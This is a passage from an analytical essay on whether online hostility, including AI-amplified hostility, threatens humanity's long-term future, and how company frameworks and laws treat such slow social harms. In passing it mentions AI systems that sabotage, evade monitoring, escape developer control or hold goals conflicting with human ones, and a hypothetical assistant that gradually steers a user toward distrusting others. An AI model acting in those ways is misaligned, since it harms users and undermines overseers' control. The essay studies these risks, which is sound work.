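It is hard to see why the damage would last, though. A town that found a reliable way to check claims would probably farm, trade and defend itself better than its neighbours, which would give them good reason to copy it. The pressure to do so might disappear if AI ran the farms and factories so well that nobody suffered for holding false beliefs. People could then disagree about everything indefinitely, but they would have little control over the systems that kept them alive. That loss of control would be a larger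 part of the catastrophe than the disagreement.

In the third hypothetical world, a global regime uses AI to keep groups divided. It sends each group stories about the crimes of the others, so that its opponents never unite. Suppose people have a one-in-five chance of escaping and recovering completely, and that otherwise their future has a tenth of the value it would have had. The expected value of their future is then 28 per cent of what it was (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 100). This 72 per cent loss meets the 50 per cent threshold but not the 90 per cent one.

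This is an enforced dystopia, and the only one of the three worlds that clearly could be an existential catastrophe. But hostility would be most useful to the regime early on, while it still depended on soldiers and officials who could refuse to obey. Later, an AI police force might control a united population as well as a divided one, and MacAskill suggests that a future dictator could design citizens who would never want to rebel. Ending the hostility at that point might not end the dictatorship.

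### Whether hostile societies are too unstable to last

One objection is that hostile societies do not stay the same for long. Their governments fall, their economies suffer, and their children may tire of the quarrel. The historical record partly supports this, since most countries that became severely polarised after 1900 recovered at least once.

MacAskill answers a more general version of the objection: history has always been in flux, so nothing people do now will have permanent effects. He compares history to a roulette wheel, on which the ball moves unpredictably for a while but always lands in one slot. Much of the change so far has come from deaths, inventions and conquests, and advanced technology might end all three. This would help a hostile society last only if it was still hostile when the changes stopped.

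A society could also keep changing in a permanent pattern. MacAskill mentions one stuck in cycles of boom and bust, and a similar society might alternate forever between hatred and reconciliation. Many countries have relapsed after recovering from polarisation, so such cycles are plausible over decades at least. But the good periods would reduce the overall loss. If a society spent half its time at 40 per cent of its potential value and half at 90 per cent, the average would be 65 per cent, and the loss would be too small to meet either threshold.

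An unstable society may also change for the worse. Suppose that in every decade a hostile world has a 5 per cent chance of becoming a lasting good society, worth 100 units, and a 5 per cent chance of becoming a lasting dictatorship, worth nothing. After three centuries, it has only about a 4 per cent chance of still being hostile. But it is as likely to end in dictatorship as in a good society, so its long-run expected value is 50 units. If a calmer world had an 8 per cent chance per decade of the good outcome and a 2 per cent chance of the bad one, its expected value would be 80 units. Hostility would then have reduced the future's expected value by 37.5 per cent, even without lasting for ever.

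These rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. But hostility has sometimes ended because one side took power and silenced the other, as in Cuba after 1959.

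## Social harms as conditions that make other catastrophes more likely

Hostility could threaten humanity's future by making some other disaster more likely, even if it is temporary and does not itself bring down civilisation. Ord calls such a condition an existential risk factor. This claim assumes less than the other two about hostility, since people would only have to be more hostile than they might otherwise have been when something dangerous happens. That also makes it easy to assert without much evidence.

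### How Ord measures a risk factor

Researchers usually divide existential risk by source, such as asteroids, engineered pandemics or AI. In 80,000 Hours' podcast interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, Ord explains that one can also ask how much lower the total would be without some condition. His example is war between great powers. He put total existential risk over the next century at one in six, and guessed that ruling out such a war would remove about a tenth of it, because countries would cooperate more and build fewer weapons. That is a reduction of about 1.7 percentage points.

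This measures risk factors and direct hazards in the same units. Ord thinks people who worry about existential risk tend to admire work on asteroids and overlook work on relations between the United States and China, although he estimates the asteroid risk at far below 1 per cent.

Hostility varies in degree, so we need to compare several levels of it. All the numbers in the table are invented. Each column gives the percentage chance of an existential catastrophe this century from each of three sources, and the totals add these up, ignoring any overlap.

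| Source | Lowest hostility | Today's hostility | Highest hostility |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 5.0 | 5.6 | 7.0 |
| Pandemics | 3.0 | 3.3 | 4.2 |
| Nuclear war | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| Total | 9.0 | 10.0 | 13.0 |

If P(h) is the total risk when hostility is at level h, then:

- Present contribution = P(today) − P(lowest) = 10 − 9 = 1 point
- Possible further contribution = P(highest) − P(today) = 13 − 10 = 3 points

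Reducing hostility from today's level could lower the risk by at most 1 point. Hostility would add 3 points if it got as bad as possible, but that may never happen. If it has a one-in-ten chance of reaching its highest level and otherwise stays where it is, the expected increase is 0.3 points.

AI's share would be smaller still. If AI caused a fifth of the difference between the lowest level of hostility and today's, and risk rose in proportion to hostility, AI-driven hostility would add 0.2 points to the risk.

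Slightly reducing a risk factor can lower total risk more than eliminating a direct hazard. Suppose hostility currently adds 1 percentage point to total risk this century, and the chance that an asteroid ends civilisation in that time is 0.001 per cent. Cutting hostility's contribution by 1 per cent would then lower total risk by 0.01 points, ten times as much as eliminating the asteroid risk altogether. Astronomers may still do more good by looking for asteroids, which they know how to do, because nobody has a proven way to make the whole world less hostile.

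A factor matters most when it acts on a large risk. If hostility made an asteroid disaster 10 per cent more likely, it would add only 0.0001 percentage points. The same proportional increase in a 5 per cent risk from AI would add half a percentage point.

Risk factors can also overlap, so reducing two of them may lower the total risk by less than the sum of their separate effects. Suppose that preventing great power war would lower total risk from 10 to 9 per cent, and that reducing hostility would do the same. If half of hostility's effect comes from making war more likely, doing both would lower the risk to about 8.5 per cent, not 8. Adding up separate estimates for hostility, distrust, polarisation and war could easily count the same danger four times.

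Ord is sceptical of arguments that rely on two unlikely disasters happening together. If each has a one-in-a-hundred chance and they are independent, the chance of both is one in 10,000. This objection is weaker for hostility because hostility already exists, so only the other disaster has to happen. But it still applies to scenarios that need extreme hostility and a rare virus in the same decade.

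### Why nobody can fill in the real numbers

To measure hostility's contribution, researchers would have to know how the risk of catastrophe would change if people became less hostile. Finding that hostile periods are dangerous would not be enough, because an approaching war can both make people hostile and raise the risk. In an update to his estimates, Ord similarly distinguishes changes in the risk itself from changes in what we know about it. Climate risk now looks lower partly because people made the world safer by cutting emissions below what they would otherwise have been, and partly because scientists learned that temperatures are less sensitive to emissions than they had feared.

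The risk from great power war is much easier to estimate than the risk from online hostility, but the estimates are still rough. In *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor*, the pseudonymous poppinfresh (2022) estimates about a 35 per cent chance of a serious, direct conflict between great powers by 2100, and a 10 per cent chance of a war deadlier than the Second World War. The model follows particular routes from war to catastrophe and assigns a probability to each step, such as the chance that a large nuclear exchange would cause a severe nuclear winter (perhaps 5 per cent). The result is a 1 to 2 per cent chance of an existential disaster caused by such a war. Some of the probabilities assigned to the steps could change tenfold with more research.

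The model leaves out international tension, the factor closest to hostility, because poppinfresh was too uncertain about its effects. Tension can block treaties and speed up weapons development. But it may also encourage states to build better defences, and countries in a divided world may be less likely to all make the same mistake. Covid, for example, might have been worse if every country had copied the policies of the United States. Online hostility would have a less direct effect, since it would first have to make governments more hostile to one another.

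Less hostility may not always mean less risk. Ord acknowledges that some conditions raise existential risk at some levels and lower it at others. People who never got angry might not notice that their leaders were taking terrible risks. If the safest level of hostility is low but not zero, the "lowest hostility" column would not be the safest.

Forecasters also get no feedback to improve their predictions of existential catastrophes, since nobody has ever observed one. *A critique of The Precipice*, which four people wrote for a contest in criticising important texts, makes this point and reports finding no evidence that forecasting is useful more than about five years ahead. The four disagreed about whether unreliable probabilities are better than none.

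### From a news feed to a failed response

The fullest account of how existing AI could act as a risk factor comes from Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*. They wanted to connect research on AI's present harms with research on existential risk, without assuming that anyone would build a machine as capable as a person. They describe seven kinds of causal path:

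- Arms race. Countries competing over AI neglect other dangers and skimp on safety.
- Great power war. Rising tension leads states to develop or use nuclear or biological weapons.
- Malicious use. People use AI to design pathogens or to spread division through social media.
- Emissions. Training large models adds to climate change.
- Surveillance. AI helps a repressive government to stay in power indefinitely.
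- Corporate power. Technology companies lobby against rules and weaken political decision-making.
- Collective behaviour. Social media changes what people believe and how well they act together.

Online hostility can make other catastrophes more likely, mainly by weakening a society's ability to respond to them. Social media companies earn money from advertising, so they rank posts to hold people's attention. This favours emotional posts, often angry ones, which contribute to polarisation and help false information spread. Hate speech and trolling then make careful discussion even harder. Elected representatives become less willing to compromise, and the public trusts them less. When a serious danger appears, parliaments struggle to pass the necessary laws and fewer people follow official advice.

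Pandemics are the clearest example. Quarantine, masks and vaccination work better when people trust those who recommend them, and Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen point to the false claims about vaccines that spread on social media during Covid. They expect a similar problem with climate change, because politicians and the public have to agree on the danger before they can do much about it.

The evidence for this path is uneven. An audit of Twitter found that its algorithm favoured posts hostile to readers' political opponents, but most experiments have found that ranking has little or no effect on how people feel about those opponents. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen make a much stronger claim when they describe a breakdown of shared understanding in the United States and other countries as "arguably driven by" social media. The pandemic example is more convincing, but it is mostly about false information,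 and people can refuse a vaccine without being hostile to anyone. Hostility itself would contribute if, for example, threats drove experienced health officials out of their jobs just before they were needed.

For hostility to affect existential risk, a somewhat more cooperative response must also be enough to prevent the catastrophe. Even a divided country would survive a mild enough virus, and even a united one might not survive a virus that was deadly and fast enough. Covid killed millions of people but never came close to ending civilisation, so it provides little evidence about how wide the range between these extremes is.

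In Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's diagram of the paths, AI's effects on relations between states connect to five of six sources of existential risk, while surveillance connects to only one. They took this as a sign that relations between states deserve particular attention, but called such comparisons speculative at best because the diagram has no probabilities. They also left out most of AI's benefits, so the diagram cannot show whether AI makes the world more or less dangerous overall.

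*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes a shorter path, in which people and institutions fail to deal with existential risk from AI because they cannot discuss it properly. This could happen, for example, if the subject became politicised. If supporters of one party treated any safety rule as an attack by the other, a government might reject a rule that would have prevented a disaster.

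This is probably the most important way hostility could add to existential risk, because it directly affects what Ord considers the largest source of that risk. He put the risk from unaligned AI, meaning AI with goals that conflict with human ones, at about one in ten over the next century. If political hostility raised that by a twentieth, it would add half a percentage point. The twentieth is a made-up figure, though, and a subject can become politicised without much abuse. ARCHES lists other reasons why discussion might suffer, such as researchers' fear of spreading dangerous information and the association of AI risk with science fiction.

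*AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (2026) describes government as a loop in which institutions take in information, process it, act, and learn from the response. AI might disrupt this loop, for example, by flooding institutions with unreliable material or with more paperwork than officials can handle. Hostility is not among the paper's seven threats, but it could also disrupt the loop at several points. People who fear abuse may stop attending public meetings, and officials who receive thousands of insults may stop reading complaints, including any that contain real warnings.

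### The slope and the avalanche

In these paths, disaster may follow even if every AI system works as designed and nobody uses one maliciously. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, call this structural risk. They argue that discussions of misuse and accidents focus on the last step before a harm, when a person abused the technology or a machine failed. A structural analysis examines how technology had already changed the choices and incentives people faced.

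One example is the role of railways in the First World War. According to a disputed but well-known interpretation, European armies depended on interlocking train timetables, so a government had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. That made it harder to stop a crisis from becoming a war, even though the trains ran properly and nobody misused them.

Competition and pressure within companies can also make AI systems less safe. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed someone, and commentators at first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched that function off. The engineers feared that oversensitive braking would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive. Better engineers might not have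 helped much under the same pressure.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this kind of risk to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving. Online hostility fits the comparison fairly well because competition can reward it. A political party that campaigns politely may lose to a vicious rival, and a platform that promotes calmer posts may lose users to one that promotes angrier ones. Punishing individual trolls would leave these incentives in place, so companies or governments would have to act together to change them.

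Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, classifies structural risks and the forces behind them, and proposes simulating how those forces interact. This would be useful because "structural" can otherwise describe almost anything. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post that builds on Zwetsloot and Dafoe's work, accepts that a separate category of structural risks would have vague boundaries. Most disasters involve a mix of malice, mistakes and bad incentives. The idea of structural risk is more useful as a reminder to look for the incentives than as a way to classify risks.

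Researchers who study ordinary disasters make a related distinction between hazard, exposure and vulnerability. An earthquake is a hazard, the people who live near the fault are exposed to it, and badly built houses make them vulnerable. Liu, Lauta and Maas applied these ideas to existential risk in their 2018 paper *Governing Boring Apocalypses*. According to Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, the paper calls for a broader understanding of the routes to existential catastrophe and includes examples in which narrow AI, built for limited tasks, would be enough.

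On this view, hostility is a vulnerability, which makes separate hazards more likely to end in catastrophe. To return to the invented table, suppose there is a 10 per cent chance this century of a pandemic that would end civilisation unless people responded well. If the response would fail 30 per cent of the time in a calm world, the risk of civilisation ending this way is 3 per cent. If today's hostility raises the failure rate to 33 per cent, the risk rises to 3.3 per cent, even though hostility did not create the virus.

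Slow harms can therefore matter to existential risk without being existential. Hostility could stay at the same level for fifty years, be quite reversible and never cause a collapse, but still determine whether a dangerous virus that appeared in one of those years caused a catastrophe. Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis requires much more, because the harms it describes have to wear society down until it can no longer recover.

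### Trajectory neglect

Even if slow harms matter, researchers may give them too little attention. In October 2026, Li and colleagues proposed the Trajectory Neglect Thesis, which is that people underestimate harms that develop over a long history of AI use when they concentrate on vivid catastrophes, single outputs and identifiable incidents. The thesis is about how people assess risk, so it could be true even if some of the neglected harms are minor.

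Li and colleagues imagine someone who keeps asking an AI assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each answer is sympathetic, plausible and free of prohibited content, so a reviewer who checked the answers one by one might approve them all. But over many conversations, the assistant learns to repeat the explanations the user accepts, until the user finds it hard to consider any others.

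People overlook such harms and struggle to detect them because they involve no striking event, have several possible causes, and have no obvious measure. A safety team can copy and inspect a dangerous answer, but a slow loss of trust in other people leaves no comparable record. An average may also hide severe harm to one group, although checking many small groups can produce false alarms.

These difficulties also affect which problems organisations address. A company can reproduce a clear failure and assign a team to fix it, but a problem that takes two years to observe may never be assigned to anyone. If managers judge safety only by what they can easily count, they will miss the harms that are harder to measure.

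A harm that is hard to see may not exist. Li and colleagues say that less visible harms are not necessarily less significant, but they do not assume that gradual harms are as severe as existential threats, or that every change in a user is harmful. Good advice changes people too, and studies have found that AI companions can briefly reduce loneliness. Li and colleagues also describe a four-week chatbot experiment that found no significant effects from the kinds of conversation participants were assigned. People who chose to use the chatbot more tended to do worse, but they may have used it more because they were already struggling.

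The thesis supports longer studies better than any particular estimate of risk. It applies less directly to online hostility than to private conversations with an assistant, because much online abuse is public and very visible. But researchers may be neglecting the question of whether years of such abuse change how well people cooperate in an emergency.

### If everything is a risk factor

Almost any social problem could make a catastrophe slightly more likely. Bad schools leave people less able to judge evidence, poverty leaves governments with less money for emergencies, and a tired official may make worse decisions. If all these are existential risk factors, calling online hostility a risk factor barely distinguishes it from other social problems.

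Ord raised this objection himself in the 80,000 Hours interview, calling the idea of risk factors "a dangerous observation" because people might use it to justify working on causes that already have plenty of support. Arden Koehler, one of the interviewers, suggested that motivated reasoning could make this worse, since people can usually find some link between existential risk and the work they already wanted to do. Ord agreed that this kind of thing worried him. He still thinks the concept is worth having, because without it researchers may consider only one direct hazard at a time.

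Spreading efforts too widely could draw money away from places where a small donation could make a noticeable difference, such as the Biological Weapons Convention. This international ban has had an annual budget of only $1.4 million, less than that of an average McDonald's restaurant, according to figures from Ord that Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen repeat. The same donation would have no noticeable effect in a general campaign for a kinder society.

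One reply is that anyone who calls something a risk factor should name the path from it to a particular catastrophe. They might say, for example, that threats drive out health officials, so an outbreak spreads for three extra weeks, rather than just that hostility weakens society. Researchers could then check whether threatened officials resign and whether their departure slows the response. But the interviewer Robert Wiblin observed that people tend to find a story more believable as it gains vivid details, even though each detail makes it less likely to be exactly right, so a named path can be too persuasive.

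Researchers who name a path from hostility to catastrophe also need to estimate the size of its effect. Nobody can directly measure a change in the probability of extinction, but researchers can measure the earlier steps, such as how much vaccination falls when trust falls, or how much longer a divided parliament takes to pass an emergency law. They would then need judgement only for the final step. Even a range as wide as 0.01 to 1 percentage point of added extinction risk would help people judge whether hostility might compete with the leading risk factors.

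The estimate then has to be compared with others. The few published figures are all rough guesses:

| Condition | Main path to catastrophe | Estimated contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Great power war | Weapons of mass destruction; less cooperation | About 1.7 points (Ord); 1 to 2 points (poppinfresh) |
| Climate change | Strain on governments and international relations | 0.1 to 1 point (Ord) |
| Online hostility | Weaker response to pandemics, AI and other dangers | No comparable estimate |

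Hostility currently passes only the first of these tests. It could plausibly make other catastrophes more likely in several ways, and one of them, politicised debate about AI, is specific enough to study, but nobody has a credible estimate of hostility's effect. It seems unlikely to matter as much as great power war, which can destroy cities as well as damage trust. It might matter as much as climate change does in Ord's estimate, since he thinks climate change contributes to risk mostly by using up governments' time and goodwill, and hostility could do that too.

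*A critique of The Precipice* argues that there is no impartial way to decide how much each consideration should count when comparing risks. One person might prioritize AI because its direct risk is highest, while another might prioritize nuclear war because it could come soon and would also make other catastrophes more likely. The critics fear that people will choose whatever weighting suits their existing views. Ord's common unit partly answers this by expressing direct risks and risk factors as changes in the same probability, but it doesn't help when nobody knows the probabilities.

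The critics suggest investing instead in resilience, such as reliable supplies of food, water and medicine, which would help in disasters that nobody had predicted. Much of this work would not require people to become less hostile, so preparing institutions to function despite hostility might protect the world from its effects better than trying to reduce it.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

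The dilution objection is that social harms could draw attention away from existential risk. Critics of existential-risk research worry instead that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. If they are right, warning about existential catastrophe could worsen social harms that make such a catastrophe more likely.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online survey experiments that tested this with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. In the first experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second, they rated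 how likely such outcomes were and how much they would matter. In the third, they rated all three.

The catastrophic headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing an existential disaster, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment, people who read them rated AI as slightly more capable of causing such harms, by 0.18 points. Whichever headlines they read, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

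In the second experiment, however, the catastrophic headlines lowered the expected impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, which just missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses tested. The larger third experiment found a non-significant rise of 0.11, so the earlier drop may well have been due to chance.

This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people forget about present harms. It is weaker evidence about newspapers, governments and charities, which have limited space, time and money and may have to choose which risks to focus on. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) draws the same distinction between individuals and institutions, and notes that the experiments leave open whether discussion of existential risk affects funding, expertise or regulators' attention.

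Bareis and colleagues report critics' concern that existential risk has already drawn political attention away from present harms. They cite a 2023 speech in which the European Commission's president repeated a warning about extinction from AI, and critics' claim that a failed California bill on catastrophic AI risks had turned American policy towards speculative threats. These examples show that existential risk has influenced politics, but they do not show that politicians would otherwise have spent the time on hate speech or discrimination. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds the distraction argument largely unsupported, because attention to immediate harms has not fallen and in some cases has grown alongside discussion of existential risk.

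Online hostility already harms people in their daily lives, and calling it an existential risk may not be a good way to make the public care about it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who study how to win public support for AI governance, argue that warnings about extinction have not produced lasting public action. They find that concern rises more when people hear about harms close to their own lives, such as lost jobs, unstable relationships and poor mental health.

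Participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments also treated existential and immediate risks as separate subjects, and the headlines covered the two separately. No group read that an immediate harm might make an existential catastrophe more likely, so the experiments did not test how people would respond to that claim.

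## Where company frameworks and laws draw the line

Few company frameworks or laws on AI mention existential risk. They call for special precautions against "severe harm", "catastrophic risk" or "systemic risk" instead, often defined by a number of deaths or a sum of money. Online hostility falls outside most of these definitions. The main exception is European law, which holds large platforms responsible for their effects on public debate even if those effects are slow and reversible.

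### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (Version 2, April 2025), the company's policy on dangers from its most capable models, defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI set this threshold high so that the worst dangers would get enough attention, and it handles many lesser harms under other policies. The threshold is still far below an existential catastrophe. A disaster that killed 5,000 people, fewer than one in a million of the world's population, would meet it.

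OpenAI tracks a capability closely, testing new models for it and preparing safeguards, if the risk it creates meets five criteria. Three areas currently qualify: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Online hostility would have to meet the same criteria:

- Plausible. There must be an identifiable path from advanced AI to severe harm. For example, someone might use a model to run thousands of fake accounts that spread hatred of a minority until mobs start killing people. Hostility probably passes.
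- Measurable. Tests of a model must closely track its potential to cause the harm. Researchers can test how readily a model writes threats, but the harm depends more on who posts them, which platforms promote them and how close the country already is to violence. Hostility probably fails.
- Severe. There must be a plausible scenario in which the harm reaches OpenAI's threshold. Mass killings would reach it. So might a worldwide rise in abuse, because the definition has no time limit, and a loss of $100 each for three billion people would come to $300 billion. Hostility passes, though nobody has shown that AI-driven abuse has done this much damage.
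- Net new. The outcome must have been out of reach with the tools of about 2021, at the same scale and cost and for the same kind of person. Ordinary abuse fails. A lone user who could send a personal, well-researched threat to every election official in a country in one afternoon might pass.
- Instantaneous or irremediable. People must feel the harm at once, or there must be no feasible way to repair it. Hostility usually builds up slowly, and platforms can change their ranking or moderate more strictly, so it fails unless those remedies have stopped working.

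Hostility in general therefore fails three of the five criteria. An AI-run campaign that set off a massacre would meet more of them, because the deaths would be immediate and the method might be new, but the danger would still be hard to measure by testing the model.

The last criterion includes slow harms that nobody could feasibly repair, as well as sudden harms, even those that people could repair within a year. "Irremediable" is also a weaker requirement than the permanence of an existential catastrophe. In its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI explained that it uses the five criteria to identify risks it should prepare for in advance. If damage is slow and repairable, a company can reasonably wait to see how serious it becomes.

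It is hard to know when to stop waiting. OpenAI reviews its categories periodically, but to review hostility it would need evidence about courts, elections and public trust, which it cannot get by testing a language model.

### The dispute over persuasion

OpenAI's framework has never had a separate category for hostility. The closest was persuasion, which was in the first version, published in December 2023 (OpenAI, 2023), and was the category most concerned with what people believe and how they treat one another. Persuasion is different from hostility, since a model can persuade people politely or insult them without changing anyone's mind. OpenAI removed the persuasion category in version 2.

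OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit its criteria, but did not specify which ones it failed. It also said that many of the problems "require solutions at a systemic or societal level". To address persuasion, it instead forbids people to use its products to manipulate political views, restricts their use in campaigning and lobbying, and investigates influence operations. It also supports technical standards and state laws that help people find out where online content came from.

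The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, agreed that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society but said this "does not get OpenAI off the hook". He pointed to the highest danger level in version 1 of OpenAI's framework, a model that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. He argued that society could not cope with such a model even if people knew it was coming. He also thought that a preparedness framework exists to track risks long before they become problems.

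Mowshowitz is right about a model that powerful. Whether a company should test for a problem doesn't depend on whether society has to help solve it. OpenAI tracks the most dangerous biological capabilities even though its plan for them includes contributing to public policy and pandemic preparedness. OpenAI could also have made persuasion a "research category", its label for capabilities that don't meet the criteria but might still contribute to severe harm, as it did with nuclear and radiological weapons in the same update.

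OpenAI's reasoning is stronger for everyday hostility. Writing an insult doesn't require an extraordinarily persuasive model, and a developer cannot tell before release how many people will see the insult or how they will respond. Platforms have much more control over both.

### Manipulation returns through the law

OpenAI was still using the Preparedness Framework in August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in an upcoming model. By then, it had returned to manipulation in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, released in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. That framework lists harmful manipulation alongside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. The category includes influence operations, election interference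 and other coordinated campaigns against democratic processes.

However, OpenAI assesses manipulation less thoroughly than the other three risks. For each of those, it describes three tiers of increasingly dangerous capability and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It has no tiers for manipulation, calls its approach "exploratory", and thinks monitoring a model after release may work better than testing it beforehand. This is plausible, because the harm depends on who uses the model and whom they target. But OpenAI can monitor only its own services, and someone could run a manipulation campaign with a model downloaded from elsewhere.

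When it released the new document, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. OpenAI therefore addresses manipulation to comply with the law, but still does not track it under its own policy.

### Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion. The latest version, *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), still includes it. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in important situations, and severe harm could reasonably result. Like OpenAI, the company describes its work in this area as exploratory.

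Google DeepMind's framework covers manipulation, though the company expects the harm to develop fairly slowly and thinks society could defend itself. It therefore sees less need for security measures that would hold back innovation. It still recommends the same level of protection against theft for models that could be used for manipulation as for those that could help with weapons or cyberattacks.

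The company has also tried to measure manipulation. In experiments that Google DeepMind (2026) described in March, researchers recorded participants' attitudes and randomly assigned them to explicit AI steering, non-explicit AI steering or no AI. They then measured attitudes again and looked for changes in behaviour. Such tests weaken the argument that nobody can measure persuasion, but a change of attitude in a short experiment does not come close to showing that a model could contribute to thousands of deaths.

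A flood of online abuse would probably not meet Google DeepMind's threshold, which concerns changes "over the course of interactions with the model". For example, a mayor who resigns after receiving ten thousand AI-written threats may never have interacted with the model. In April 2026 the company also began to track capabilities that could cause significant but less than severe harm, though only for weapons and for models that might undermine human control. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on that update, welcomes the new levels but criticises the company for relying on its own judgement with little outside accountability.

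Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has the definition closest to existential risk. Version 3.4, which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current on 2 December, defines catastrophic risk as the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or time limit and does not require a single event, so a slow decline could count in principle. But the policy's specific thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, AI systems that might commit sabotage, and automated research. Anthropic leaves other harms to its usage policy and its research on societal impacts.

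Anthropic also has a separate document for its legal obligations. Anthropic did not name manipulation among the risks when it announced the document in December 2025, but by July 2026 it was describing it as covering harmful manipulation too (Anthropic, 2026).

Anthropic and Google DeepMind already use the idea of a risk factor, though not for hostility. Anthropic's threshold for sabotage covers acts that would lead to "irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe". Google DeepMind calls AI that speeds up AI research a "cross-cutting risk factor" because it may leave society less able to manage other dangers. Hostility might have a similar effect, so a company that accepts this reasoning cannot dismiss hostility just because it isn't a catastrophe in itself. The company could more reasonably argue that it can test a model's ability to do research or evade monitoring,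 but nobody has a credible estimate of how much hostility raises the odds of a catastrophe.

### California's "single incident"

In September 2025, California enacted SB 53, the first U.S. law to make developers of the most powerful models disclose how they manage catastrophic risk. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

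A risk has to meet three conditions to count as catastrophic under the law:

- Scale. It could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage.
- Single incident. All of that harm would come from one incident.
- Conduct. In that incident, the model would give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escape the control of its developer or user, or act without meaningful human oversight. In the last case, the act must be a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

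Online hostility would usually fail the last two requirements. If a hundred people killed themselves after years of abuse, the death toll would be high enough, but the deaths would not come from one incident, and insults and hate speech are not on the list of conduct. A harassment campaign run by a person using AI might also fall outside the definition because that person may be providing human oversight.

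An earlier draft of SB 53 left more room for slow harm. In July 2025, the bill covered harm to more than 100 people from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The final wording, given in the committee's later analysis of *SB 53*, lowers the number to 50 people but keeps only "a single incident", dropping the words most likely to cover a long campaign.

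Suppose an AI system ran an extortion scheme without human oversight, and 120 of its victims came to serious harm, one at a time, over a year. The July wording would have covered this, but the final wording probably wouldn't unless a court treated the whole scheme as one incident.

The law's definition of catastrophic risk may also be slow to change. From 2027, California's Department of Technology will recommend yearly updates to the law's definitions of covered models and developers, but not to this definition.

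SB 53's threshold is very low by the standards of existential risk research, since an accident that killed 60 people could count as catastrophic. Yet the law could fail to cover an existential catastrophe such as a gradual shift to permanent worldwide dictatorship, if no single incident along the way met all three conditions.

### Europe's broader definitions

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, uses the term "systemic risk" for large-scale dangers that the most capable general-purpose models pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The danger does not have to involve deaths or a single incident, so a gradual loss of trust in elections could qualify.

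A Code of Practice from July 2025 gives developers one way to comply with the Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), companies that sign the Code must follow a structured process to identify systemic risks, considering the nature and sources of each. They must also assess four risks specified in the Code, including harmful manipulation. The Code's objectives, as given in Zacherl's online edition, include protecting democracy and the rule of law.

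Under the Code, companies have to consider whether a harm would be difficult or impossible to reverse, how quickly it could arise, and whether it could set off other harms. These features strengthen the case for calling a risk systemic, but a reversible harm can still qualify. The Code's examples of risks to consider include damage to democratic processes and hateful or radicalising content.

Online hostility could be a systemic risk under the Code if a company concluded that its model's advanced capabilities contributed enough to it. But the Code leaves much of that analysis to the companies. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not list hostility as a separate risk.

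The Digital Services Act, an EU law from 2022, fits online hostility much better. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must, at least once a year, assess the risks their services create, and they must take reasonable steps to reduce them. These risks include the spread of illegal content, such as illegal hate speech, and harm to civic discourse, elections, public security and people's mental well-being. The law's preamble suggests irreversibility as one way to judge how serious a harm is, but platforms must address reversible harms too.

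This law also covers the use of AI with the most evidence about hostility. Platforms have to examine how their recommender systems and moderation affect these risks, and the European Commission can fine them up to 6 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover. The company frameworks, SB 53 and the AI Act's rules on systemic risk all concern large general-purpose models. Software that only ranks posts is not usually such a model, so it could show angry posts to hundreds of millions of people without being covered by any of those frameworks or rules.

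It is hard to say how much the Digital Services Act requires a platform to do about hostility, because "civic discourse" is a vague phrase and much hostility is legal. Platforms also write their own risk assessments, although independent auditors have to check whether they comply with the Act. Regulators, like researchers, would have trouble working out how much hostility there would have been if a platform had ranked its posts differently.

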